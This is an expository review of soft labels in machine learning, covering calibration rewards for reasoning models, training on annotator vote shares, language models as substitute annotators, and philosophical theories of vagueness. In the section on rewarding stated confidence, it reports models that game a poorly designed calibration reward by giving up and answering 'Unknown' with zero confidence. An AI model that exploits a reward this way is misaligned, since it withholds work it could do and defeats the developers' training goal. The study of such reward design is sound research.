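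Hard labels from continuations can also be wrong. Suppose a step counts as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. If the completer recovers from a wrong step a quarter of the time, that step has a 90% chance of being labelled correct. *SCAN* (2025) attributes such errors to the completer's limitations. *GenPRM* (2025) also found many wrong steps with scores above zero. It divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it. On a hard problem where the rate stays at 0.25, the ratio is 1, so the problem's difficulty no longer lowers the step's score.

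Other researchers prefer the soft labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) trains on them because they also reflect the difficulty of the problem and the completer's uncertainty, which is a good reason if the aim is to predict success. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) says that soft labels near 0.5 contribute weaker gradients and so limit the influence of uncertain estimates. This is true only when the model's output is also near 0.5, since a label of 0.5 produces a large gradient if the model outputs 0.95.

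*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) avoids the conflict by training on two labels, a yes-or-no label for whether the step is correct and another for the chance of reaching the right answer. The distinction also affects how to score a whole solution. If three successive steps each leave a 50% chance of success, multiplying the scores gives 12.5%, although the chance is still 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that for models trained on continuations, the last step's score works better than the product.

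### Learning credences from hard outcomes

A model can learn credences without soft labels if it is trained on the right answers, coded 1 for true and 0 for false, with a proper scoring rule. This is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the model's probability equals the true one. The Brier score, for example, is the squared error (q − a)², where q is the model's probability and a is the coded answer. Its expected value is lowest when q equals the mean of a, which is the statement's true probability p, and the expected penalty is then p(1 − p). Cross-entropy on hard labels, also called the log score, is proper too.

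On the 200 bridges, a model that always outputs 0.7 has an average Brier penalty of 0.21, while one that uses the builder's name and outputs 0.95 or 0.45 averages about 0.15. Training on the opening dates therefore rewards the model for using evidence that the labeller lacked, whereas training on the labeller's 0.7 penalises it for doing so. The resulting credence is based on the model's own evidence. Each date is a hard label, so the model needs many bridges that look alike to it to learn intermediate values. Even then, the outputs of a model with enough capacity to memorise each bridge could drift towards 0 and 1.

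### Rewarding stated confidence

Language models that reason at length before answering are usually trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes answers with a high reward more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so this reward does not encourage the model to express doubt.

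Damani and colleagues changed the reward in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model states a confidence q along with its answer and receives

reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence is q = p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

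A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the relevant paragraphs were removed to vary the uncertainty. The standard reward gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at nearly the same accuracy. On six datasets unlike the HotpotQA training data, it reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

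The prompt for RLCR also asks the model to analyse its own uncertainty, so Damani and colleagues tested the effects of the analysis and the reward separately. Adding the analysis to the model with the standard reward reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The correctness term in the reward is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt with the best possible confidence. Under every reward listed, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 or arbitrarily close to it.

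| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance of being right | Honest attempt, 70% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| Correctness minus log penalty | −0.31 | 0.09 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.21 | −0.21 |

Wherever the number is negative, the model does better by giving up. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. With the Brier or log penalty alone, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. When the reward was correctness minus twice the Brier penalty, its accuracy on a modified HotpotQA was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when the reward was for correctness only. The model had learned to answer "Unknown"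 with a confidence of 0 when it was unlikely to be right.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds a second number, the model's confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if its two confidences differ. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for being confident in the reasoning. Lee and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. The standard reward gave a calibration error of 0.50 and an accuracy of 47.6%, RLCR gave 0.20 and 46.0%, and the new method gave 0.16 and 47.3%.

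With the added penalties, the combined reward is no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the reward is highest at a stated confidence of about 58%. Smaller weights reduce this gap. Since these models are overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, some of the improvement may come from the penalties lowering stated confidence in general.

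*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends reinforcement learning when a developer can observe only the result of the action taken. For example, if a system forwards a message to one department, the developer may learn that the choice was wrong without learning which department was right. When the right answer is known, training directly on a proper scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less noise.

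All of these methods need an answer key. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. They mark each answer as completely right or wrong and leave partial credit to future work. A register of opening dates can serve as the key for bridges. For the rude reply, a developer would first have to decide what counts as a correct answer. The obvious choice is the majority verdict, which would make three of the ten annotators wrong.

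## Soft labels as shares of annotators

If a soft label is the share of annotators who chose a label, it only records how the group voted, so the three people who did not find the reply rude were not necessarily wrong.

### Disagreement that persists

Developers usually ask a few people to label each item, keep the majority answer and discard the rest. Plank argues that this throws away information, and prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. In one of Plank's examples, someone asks whether everything is OK and hears "I'm just mad at my agent". An annotator could reasonably read that as a yes or a no, but a majority vote would record only one as correct.

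The argument depends on annotators disagreeing for reasons beyond carelessness. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with natural language inference. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each. If people scatter around one right answer, their ratings should form a single hump. The researchers therefore held back ten ratings for each pair, fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and tested both on the ten.

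For most pairs, the ratings formed a single hump. In 20% of pairs, a second group accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Raters split, for example, over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Where the two models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted the held-back ratings better. Raters disagreed more when they saw more context, with the variance of their ratings rising from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Long texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the rise, but tiredness should spread ratings around a single hump rather than create a second one.

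Two humps show that raters fall into groups, but not that both groups are reasonable. The deceptive bridges from the previous section could also produce two humps, with the larger one around the wrong date.

### A hundred votes per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 judgements on each of 4,645 items. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has become the standard material for research on annotator shares. About two-thirds of the items are sentence pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and the researchers chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. (Because they picked contested pairs, these rates are far higher than they would be for the datasets as a whole.)

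In one pair, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said this follows, but 93 of the hundred new annotators said it might or might not be true. In another pair, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The hundred new annotators split evenly between "follows" and "might or might not".

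Nie and colleagues tried to exclude careless workers with a test of five easy items, which about two in five applicants failed, and later with hidden checks, which made up one item in ten. But they told workers who felt uncertain to choose the best category anyway. So, as with the ambiguous digits, the even split over the parachute doesn't show whether people were divided or unsure.

### Training on shares instead of majority votes

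Singh and colleagues compared classifiers trained on vote shares with those trained on the majority label from the same votes. They used the SNLI and MNLI part of ChaosNLI, 3,700 texts from POPQUORN, each rated for politeness by about seven people, and 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, selected to include many that annotators disagreed on. A large pretrained model turned each text or photograph into a fixed list of numbers, and they trained only a small two-layer network on those numbers.

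They measured accuracy against the majority label, KL divergence from the vote shares, and the correlation between the entropy of the model's probabilities and the entropy of the votes. Entropy is zero for a unanimous vote and highest for an even split, so the correlation is high if the model spreads its probability most widely on the items that divide people most.

| Dataset | Accuracy, hard → soft | KL divergence, hard → soft | Entropy correlation, hard → soft |
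|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 | 0.13 → 0.28 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 | 24% higher |
| CIFAR-10H, selected photographs | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 | 0.35 → 0.49 |

The difference in accuracy is statistically significant only on ChaosNLI. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but that figure is for the photographs alone. The average over the three datasets is about 20%. Some reduction was expected, since training on soft labels minimises KL divergence. Neither kind of training optimises entropy correlation, so the gains there are more informative.

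Singh and colleagues call disagreement between annotators epistemic uncertainty, and they also write that the distribution of annotations "is the ground truth". This combines two different readings. If the annotators are uncertain about some fact, then that fact is the truth and their votes are evidence about it, whereas if the votes are themselves the truth, the annotators have nothing further to be uncertain about.

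The difference matters for photographs, because most annotators can be wrong about what one shows. *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a CIFAR-10H photograph that 33 people labelled a dog, 13 a deer and 4 a horse. The correct label is "deer". A model that outputs 0.66 for "dog" matches the votes but is wrong about the animal. Treating the votes as the truth is easier to defend for politeness, because there is no separate fact to check them against.

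The gain from soft labels could also arise because asking more people often corrects a wrong original label. Pavlovic and colleagues controlled for this by also training on the majority of their new votes. On the handwritten digits that divided their annotators, one small network got 69.8% right with the new majority labels and 73.7% with soft labels that counted "unsure" as half a yes, so the soft labels helped beyond the correction. Singh and colleagues avoid the problem because both of their targets come from the same votes.

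*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, testing 14 training methods on six datasets with a small and a large language model. The two simplest methods did best: training on soft labels, and repeated labelling, which enters each vote as a separate hard label. Each beat majority-vote training in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure, and most of the exceptions involved measures that score only the top answer. A more elaborate method, which trained on whichever vote the model already gave the highest probability, did worse than majority voting on ChaosNLI.

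Repeated labelling and soft labels have the same average gradient, but repeated labelling did better on ChaosNLI with the large model (8 billion parameters). Longer training did not explain the difference. Repeated labelling also made the training data a hundred times larger, which few developers would accept for a modest gain.

Kurniawan and colleagues propose soft accuracy, which measures the overlap between the annotators' votes and the model's output. If annotators split evenly between two labels and the model outputs 0.2 and 0.8, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. An older measure, based on a symmetric variant of KL divergence, gives the same output more than 0.9 out of 1. The idea of soft accuracy comes from the analysis of satellite images, where a patch of land can be partly water. The formula treats a patch that is half water the same as a patch that half of the analysts call water,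 although the two are different.

To find out which measures to trust, the researchers had 18 lawyers compare the outputs of different methods on real requests for legal help. Entropy correlation agreed poorly with the lawyers' judgements. It ignores which answer got the votes, so a model that outputs 0.3 for every share of 0.7 would get a perfect score. But the lawyers had to judge which output was more accurate, and entropy correlation measures how well a model ranks items by disagreement, so it was bound to do badly. MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), an article from the university of one of the researchers, adds that the test used a single private dataset. Entropy correlation is still useful if a second measure checks whether the shares are right.

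### How many people to ask

If a fraction s of a population would say yes, the share of yes answers among n annotators chosen randomly from it has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many annotators. For s = 0.7, the standard error is 0.20 with five annotators and 0.05 with a hundred.

A small panel can be very misleading about a single item. If 70% of all annotators would say yes to an item, and five are picked at random, there is a 17% chance that all five will say yes, which makes the item look undisputed, and a 16% chance that most will say no.

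Having few annotators matters less for training. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters on 2,179 ChaosNLI items, using random subsets of the hundred votes on each item. The last two columns of the table show how much each subset size improved on majority labels, as a percentage of the improvement from all hundred votes.

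| Votes per item | Standard error for a true share of 0.7 | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

A label based on three votes is inaccurate, but the errors go in different directions on different items, so training averages many of them out. According to Kohli, the two columns differ because KL divergence depends mostly on the largest share, which a few votes estimate fairly well, whereas ranking items by disagreement also requires the smaller shares. The pattern was similar for 990 conversations rated for safety, where three votes gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in ranking.

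The figures somewhat overstate how well small panels work. Kohli used all hundred votes per item on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training, which a developer with three votes per item could not do. The experiment also kept the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether a thousand votes help more when spread over a hundred items or over a thousand.

Label smoothing produces soft targets without extra annotation, and Kohli tested whether it could replace the votes. At five strengths of smoothing, the entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with plain majority labels, compared with 0.64 for the real shares. Very strong smoothing (ε = 0.5) did better than the real shares on the most contested third of the items, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, but worse on the least contested third, with 0.265 against 0.121. Smoothing treats every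 item alike, so an amount that suits the contested items is too much for the clear ones. Plain majority labels scored better than the real shares on a conventional calibration measure, which counts only the majority label as correct. This is an instance of the problem that Baan and colleagues identified.

Results depend on the model as well as the label. On ChaosNLI, Singh and colleagues left the pretrained model unchanged and reached an entropy correlation of only 0.28. Kohli adjusted the whole model, which had already been trained on other natural language inference datasets.

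Kohli also trained on the labels of 80 annotators and tested against those of the other 20. The entropy correlation was 0.58 when training on shares and at most 0.42 with label smoothing, so the model had learned more than the habits of the 80 annotators. But all 100 came from the same screened pool, so the test doesn't show whether the result holds for other groups.

### Which population

More votes reduce sampling error but not bias in who votes. Suppose a hundred people judge the rude reply. Eighty belong to a group in which 65% find it rude, and twenty to a group in which 90% do. The share who find it rude is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.70. In the forum where the reply appeared, the two groups are equally large, so the share among its readers is 0.775. Adding a thousand annotators recruited in the same way would still give a share of about 0.70.

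Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, recommend treating annotation like a survey. The developer defines the target population, recruits by quota, records the annotators' backgrounds and reweights the answers if some groups are over-represented. They cite an analysis which found that the developers of major language models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were after 2022. Without such records, nobody can do the calculation in the previous paragraph. Even with them, reweighting corrects only for recorded traits, and it makes the result depend more on small groups. In the example, the share among the twenty people has a standard error of 0.07, and reweighting raises their weight in the result from a fifth to a half.

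The share of a named population that would choose a label is as much a fact as the average rent in a named city, so a model can learn it even though the number changes with the panel. The difficulty is choosing the population, which survey methods cannot settle. For example, a moderator who wants to predict complaints needs the share among the forum's readers, while one who wants to protect people from abuse may care more about the share among its usual targets.

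Xu and colleagues think the variation is worth preserving as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), whatever it does for a model's scores, because it reflects people's different values. Experiments on accuracy cannot confirm or refute this. Other experiments can test whether keeping the votes helps the people whom a majority vote ignores, and the early evidence is mixed. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (2026) reports that training on the variation made models fairer than training on majority votes, but only in certain configurations.

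### What the dissenting votes mean

The share counts every vote the same way, whatever the reason for it. Of the three people who said the reply was not rude, one may have misread it, another may have taken it as a joke between friends, and the third may not see bluntness as a fault. A fourth person might find the reply borderline and vote differently on different days.

This hardly matters for predicting how people will vote, but it does matter for deciding what to do next, since more context might change the mind of the person who saw a joke but not of the one who approves of bluntness. Some of the disagreement may also come from unclear instructions rather than from the reply. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that clarifying vague coding instructions made people agree more often about the same texts. A share therefore depends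 on the wording of the question as well as on the population.

Even when annotators are experts, researchers need to separate mistakes from variation in judgement. In Kurniawan and colleagues' legal dataset, practising lawyers often assigned the same problem to different areas of law. The researchers treat all of these labels as valid because the lawyers are qualified, but qualified lawyers can still make mistakes, such as overlooking a clause in a lease.

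When annotators are less careful, their mistakes can outweigh the information in their votes. Uma and colleagues studied two datasets, one for tagging parts of speech and one for classifying photographs of places, in which the average annotator was right less than 70% of the time. For 11% of the items, no annotator chose the correct label. Models trained on soft labels made from these votes reached accuracies of 80.0% and 84.9%, compared with 89.2% and 97.2% for models trained on the correct labels. On CIFAR-10H, where annotators were right 95% of the time and each photograph had about fifty votes, soft labels gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct labels (66.6% against 65.2%).

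A well-supported minority may also be right, like the 13 people who saw a deer. This can happen even when no zoological fact settles the question. If only three in ten readers recognise an allusion in a reply as a slur, 0.3 is an accurate share, but those three know something the other seven don't.

Defenders of the share reading can fairly reply that a share doesn't imply that the majority was right, and that it keeps the minority in the data, where a majority vote would erase it. But 0.3 looks the same whether three people recognised a slur or three people misclicked. Xu and colleagues suggest a better approach based on courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions beside it. A later court can use the reasons in a dissent, which it could not get from the vote count alone. For annotation, this would mean storing the annotators' reasons along with their votes.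 They also propose measuring "minority regret", or how much worse a group fares under the common model than under one trained for that group.

### Language models as substitute annotators

Collecting a hundred votes per item is expensive, so developers would like language models to supply them. Nakamura and colleagues give the most encouraging evidence. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers themselves answered the same yes-or-no questions about the texts, with the same instructions. Apart from one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that the researchers had disagreed on.

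This is good evidence that models can find contested texts, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate shares of annotators, because three coders can only produce shares of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The coders were also all doctoral students at one university, which is a narrow population.

Emotion is harder for the models. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had four language models label each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, using 28 categories. The entropy of the models' answers had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the human votes, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model trained on the human labels. The language models came closest to people on emotions with obvious keywords, such as gratitude and love, and did badly on approval and realisation, which readers have to infer from context.

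Each comment had only three to five human votes, so none of these models could have come near a correlation of 1. On a different task, Kohli found that the entropy of three votes correlates at just 0.44 with the entropy of a hundred votes. Even so, the language models' scores are low, since the small model was tested against the same noisy votes and scored twice as high.

The method may partly explain this. Drawing 40 answers from one model is more like asking one person 40 times than asking 40 people, and the spread of answers depends on the temperature, which the developer sets. Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge that this spread is not the same as human disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared sampling with asking a model directly what proportion of annotators would say yes. The direct question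 came closer to the human shares in 92.5% of comparisons.

Ni and colleagues also tested models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On items that divided the annotators, these models came closer to the human shares than conventional models of the same size in only 18% of comparisons. Training that rewards one correct answer may lead a model to favor a single answer on every question. The models tested belong to the DeepSeek-R1 family from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), in its survey of related work, says recent studies found that models' label distributions partly agree with people's and that the agreement varies by model.

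When a language model outputs that 70% of annotators would call a reply rude, the number is an estimate, not a count of their answers. Training on such estimates is distillation from a teacher model and carries the risks described earlier. Nakamura and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which developers run several models, send the texts on which the models disagree to people, and use the people's answers to improve the instructions. This saves human effort on texts that everybody reads the same way. But if none of the models labels a text as some group of people would, the models will agree and nobody will review the text, so people should also label a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

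## Soft labels as degrees of truth

If a soft label of 0.7 for "he is tall" is a degree of truth, it measures how true the statement is, not how confident the annotators are or how many of them agree. Many philosophers doubt that truth comes in degrees. The arguments for degrees of truth, and for most of the alternatives, grew out of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap.

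### The sorites paradox

A man of 192 cm is tall. One millimetre can't make the difference between tall and not tall, so a man of 191.9 cm is tall too, and so is a man of 191.8 cm. Repeating this step 290 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a man of 163 cm is tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, who asked how many grains of wheat make a heap (*soros* in Greek).

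Denying that a millimetre never matters would block the reasoning, but it implies that some man is tall while a man one millimetre shorter is not. The psychologist Hampton observes in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (2007) that there is arguably no precise height at which a man becomes tall. Theories of vagueness differ over where the reasoning goes wrong, and so over what a grader's 0.7 for the 178 cm man means.

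### What each theory makes of 0.7

Degree theorists hold that the claim that someone is tall becomes gradually less true as the person's height decreases. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen and the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, proposed replacing the two classical truth values with all the numbers from 0 to 1. For them, and for Smith (2008) in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, the grader's 0.7 is itself a truth value.

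With a rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, degrees of truth avoid the sorites paradox. "If A, then B" is fully true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the drop in truth from A to B. Over the 290 steps, the degree for "tall" falls from 1 to 0, so the average drop is 1/290 and the average step is true to degree of about 0.997. People accept each step because it is very nearly true, but the small shortfalls add up. The philosopher Kenton Machina called an argument valid only if its conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise. The sorites fails that test because every premise is true to a degree close to 1 and the conclusion is true to degree 0.

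Timothy Williamson and other epistemicists keep classical logic and accept a consequence that most people find incredible, that there is an exact height at which men become tall and nobody can know what it is. The line depends on how all speakers are disposed to use the word, which no one could survey in full. A speaker who drew it in the right place would only be lucky, because a man a millimetre shorter would have looked the same. On this theory the man of 178 cm is either tall or not, so 0.7 can't be how true the statement is. It can only be the grader's credence that the line lies at 178 cm or below. The probability that the line falls within any given millimetre between 163 and 192 cm then averages 0.0034, the same as the degree theorist's average shortfall. The same numbers can therefore be interpreted as degrees of truth under one theory and as credences under the other.

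Being unsure whether someone is old doesn't feel like being unsure when the bridge opened, though it should if there is a hidden line between old and not old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness reports Hartry Field's remark that a rational man cannot fear that he has just passed the threshold into being old. Epistemicists can answer that if people do become old, someone who bets against every candidate threshold must lose one of the bets, so they should give each candidate some small probability. This answer assumes that each bet is either won or lost, which a degree theorist would deny.

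Asking people where the line falls does not settle whether there is one, either. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), re-examine Bonini and colleagues' experiment with 652 Italian students. Some students gave the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and others gave the greatest height that makes it false. In one trial the averages were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm. Bonini and colleagues took the 11 cm gap as a sign that people know there is a line but don't know where it is, so they answer cautiously. Alxatib and Pelletier take it as a sign that neither "tall" nor "not tall" applies in between.

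Supervaluationism, classically stated in Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), holds that usage has never settled where "tall" begins. On this view, the word can be made precise in many admissible ways, called sharpenings, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Alxatib and Pelletier illustrate this with three sharpenings, which put the cutoff at 177, 180 and 182 cm. A man of 185 cm is tall on all three and a man of 170 cm on none. A man of 178 cm is tall on only one, so the statement that he is tall is neither true nor false.

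Fine's theory does not give him a number. Hans Kamp and David Lewis developed a version with degrees, in which the number can be the share of sharpenings that make the statement true. Here the share is a third, and it would be 0.7 if seven of ten equally weighted sharpenings put the cutoff at or below 178 cm. Somebody still has to decide which sharpenings are admissible and how much weight each one gets. The theory also has the awkward consequence that "Some man is tall while a man a millimetre shorter is not" is true on every sharpening, although no single height is the lowest that counts as tall on all of them.

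The same arithmetic can produce a credence. Lassiter, in *Vagueness, Interpretation, and Probabilistic Belief*, supposes that a listener is unsure which perfectly precise language the speaker is using. The probability that a man counts as tall is the total probability of the languages in which "tall" applies to him. A label of 0.7 would then measure the listener's uncertainty about the speaker's language, even though both can see how tall the man is.

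In *Vagueness* (1937), Max Black proposed measuring how consistently speakers apply a word to each item in a series and plotting the results as a "consistency profile". For "tall", the curve would run from nearly unanimous agreement at 192 cm to nearly unanimous rejection at 163 cm. A value of 0.7 at 178 cm would be how often speakers apply the word to a man of that height. It is a kind of annotator share, and it requires neither hidden lines nor partial truth. Zadeh acknowledged a debt to Black, and a fuzzy-logic curve for "tall" can look exactly like a consistency profile, with the difference appearing only when someone combines the numbers.

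### The test by compound statements

Suppose a man gets 0.5 for "tall" and 0.5 for "bald". What should he get for "tall and bald"?

| Reading of the two labels | "Tall and bald" | "Tall and not tall" |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of truth, usual rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credences about independent matters | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shares of sharpenings | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| Shares of consistent annotators | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |

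The usual rule for degrees gives "A and B" the lower of the two values, and gives "not A" 1 minus the value of A. Probabilities multiply if the two matters are independent. With ten annotators, the answer depends on who voted for what. If the same five people call the man tall and bald, the share for both is 0.5. If five call him tall and the other five call him bald, it is 0. (Stephen Schiffer's account of partial belief in vague statements also keeps confidence in "old and bald" as high as in either half.)

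This question comes up whenever a dataset has separate labels for "rude" and "off-topic" and a developer needs one for "rude and off-topic". If both labels are 0.5, that doesn't determine the combined label. Multiplying them assumes independence, and taking the minimum assumes a particular theory of truth. Finding the share of annotators who would apply both labels would take a new round of annotation.

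"Tall and bald" is a weak test of the theories, though, because most rows of the table allow it to get 0.5. "Tall and not tall" is a better test. Under the usual rule, it gets 0.5 when "tall" gets 0.5, and 0.3 when "tall" gets 0.7. But it isn't true on any sharpening, and any coherent credence in it is 0. Fine simply said it was "surely" false.

### Experiments on "tall and not tall"

Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 undergraduates a picture of five men in a police line-up, with apparent heights from 5′4″ to 6′6″. The students marked four statements about each man, presented in a random order, as true, false or "can't tell". The answers for the man of 5′11″ (180 cm) were as follows.

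| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted the contradiction than rejected it, but only three of the 76 accepted both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" when judging them separately. If people accepted "A and B" only when they accepted each half, the share accepting the contradiction could not exceed 25%. The zero in the table's last row is correct only if annotators follow textbook logic, which many of these students did not.

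The figures also matter to anyone who collects annotator shares for a single vague word, because the label can depend on how the question is phrased. The share for "he is tall" was 0.46. If a developer instead asked the same people whether the same man is *not* tall, and subtracted the yes-share from 1, the result would be 0.75.

These results are somewhat hard for epistemicism to explain, because students who thought there was a hidden line they didn't know could have chosen "can't tell", and few did. The results also do not show that people believe contradictions. Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" has a strict reading (tall on every sharpening) and a loose one (tall on at least one). People normally take the strict reading, so they deny both that a borderline man is tall and that he is not tall. "Tall and not tall" would be trivially false on the strict reading, so they look for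 a reading that makes sense and take the phrase to mean "borderline".

In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) showed 149 students a slide with seven pairs of a circle and a square, from far apart to touching. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). One version was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square." The highest average for any pair was 4.1, just above the midpoint of the scale. This seems to support the minimum rule, which allows such a sentence to be at most half true.

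The average is misleading because the students disagreed about which pair was the borderline one. Ripley found that the students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, or about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the most common was 7. Just over half of the students gave ratings that rose to a peak somewhere in the middle and then fell. Fourteen gave a 1 every time, which fits the view that no contradiction is even slightly true.

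A degree theorist could say that a student who chooses 7 is only half asserting the sentence. But then some other scale would have to measure the degrees of truth, and Ripley asks what it could be. Ripley's preferred theory counts borderline contradictions as fully true, but then it is unclear why the students did not agree more strongly. Another version of the sentence, "The circle both is and isn't near the square", got similar ratings although it contains "near" only once. This is hard to reconcile with explanations in which "near" changes its meaning halfway through the sentence.

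Researchers have since modelled such answers without degrees of truth. Égré derives them from noisy perception of heights and a personal criterion for "tall", while Blutner, Pothos and Bruza use quantum probability in *A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness*. Some defenders of fuzzy logic doubt that the answers reveal much about meaning, since people rarely encounter such sentences and may improvise. The experiments don't confirm the value of 0.5, but they weaken the objection to degrees of truth that everybody finds "tall and not tall" plainly false.

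### Objections to degrees

It is hard to justify a label of 0.7 over one of 0.71. Fermüller (2010), reviewing Smith's book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, illustrates the problem with the claim that somebody is nice to degree 0.873. Smith answers that the way people use a word allows many acceptable assignments of degrees, rather than a single correct one. A man of 178 cm might be tall to degree 0.66 on one assignment and 0.74 on another, but all of them put his degree of tallness closer to that of a man of 179 cm than to that of a man of 165 cm. A label of 0.7 then stands for a range, and an error of 0.04 is small compared with the sampling error of a ten-person panel.

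Smith's answer works less well for words with several dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites notes that two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness in such a way that neither is redder. Similarly, one reply may be curt and another mocking, with no fact about which is ruder, but giving each a number for rudeness means rating one ruder or both equally rude.

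A related worry is that degrees multiply the sharp lines they were supposed to remove. If a man of 192 cm is tall to degree 1, there must be a minimum height for being tall to degree 1, and other lines where the degree passes 0.9 or 0.5. Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, because it is unclear where the unclear cases begin.

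Smith divides this worry into two problems. The first is a sudden change from true to false between men who look alike, which degrees remove because a millimetre changes the value only slightly. The second is where the lines fall, and Smith again answers that there are many acceptable assignments, which put the lines in different places. This reply seems fair for anyone who uses degrees as training targets, because putting the top of the curve at 191 instead of 192 cm changes no label by much. It is more contentious as a theory of language. Fermüller notes that those who explain vagueness by shifts of conversational context still want to distinguish clear borderline cases from borderline borderline cases.

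The truth-functionality objection concerns the rules for compound statements. Suppose a man of 177 cm is tall to degree 0.65 and a man of 178 cm is tall to degree 0.7. The minimum rule makes "the shorter man is tall and the taller man is not" true to degree 0.3. But the taller man meets any standard of tallness that the shorter man meets, so it is hard to see how the statement could be true to any degree.

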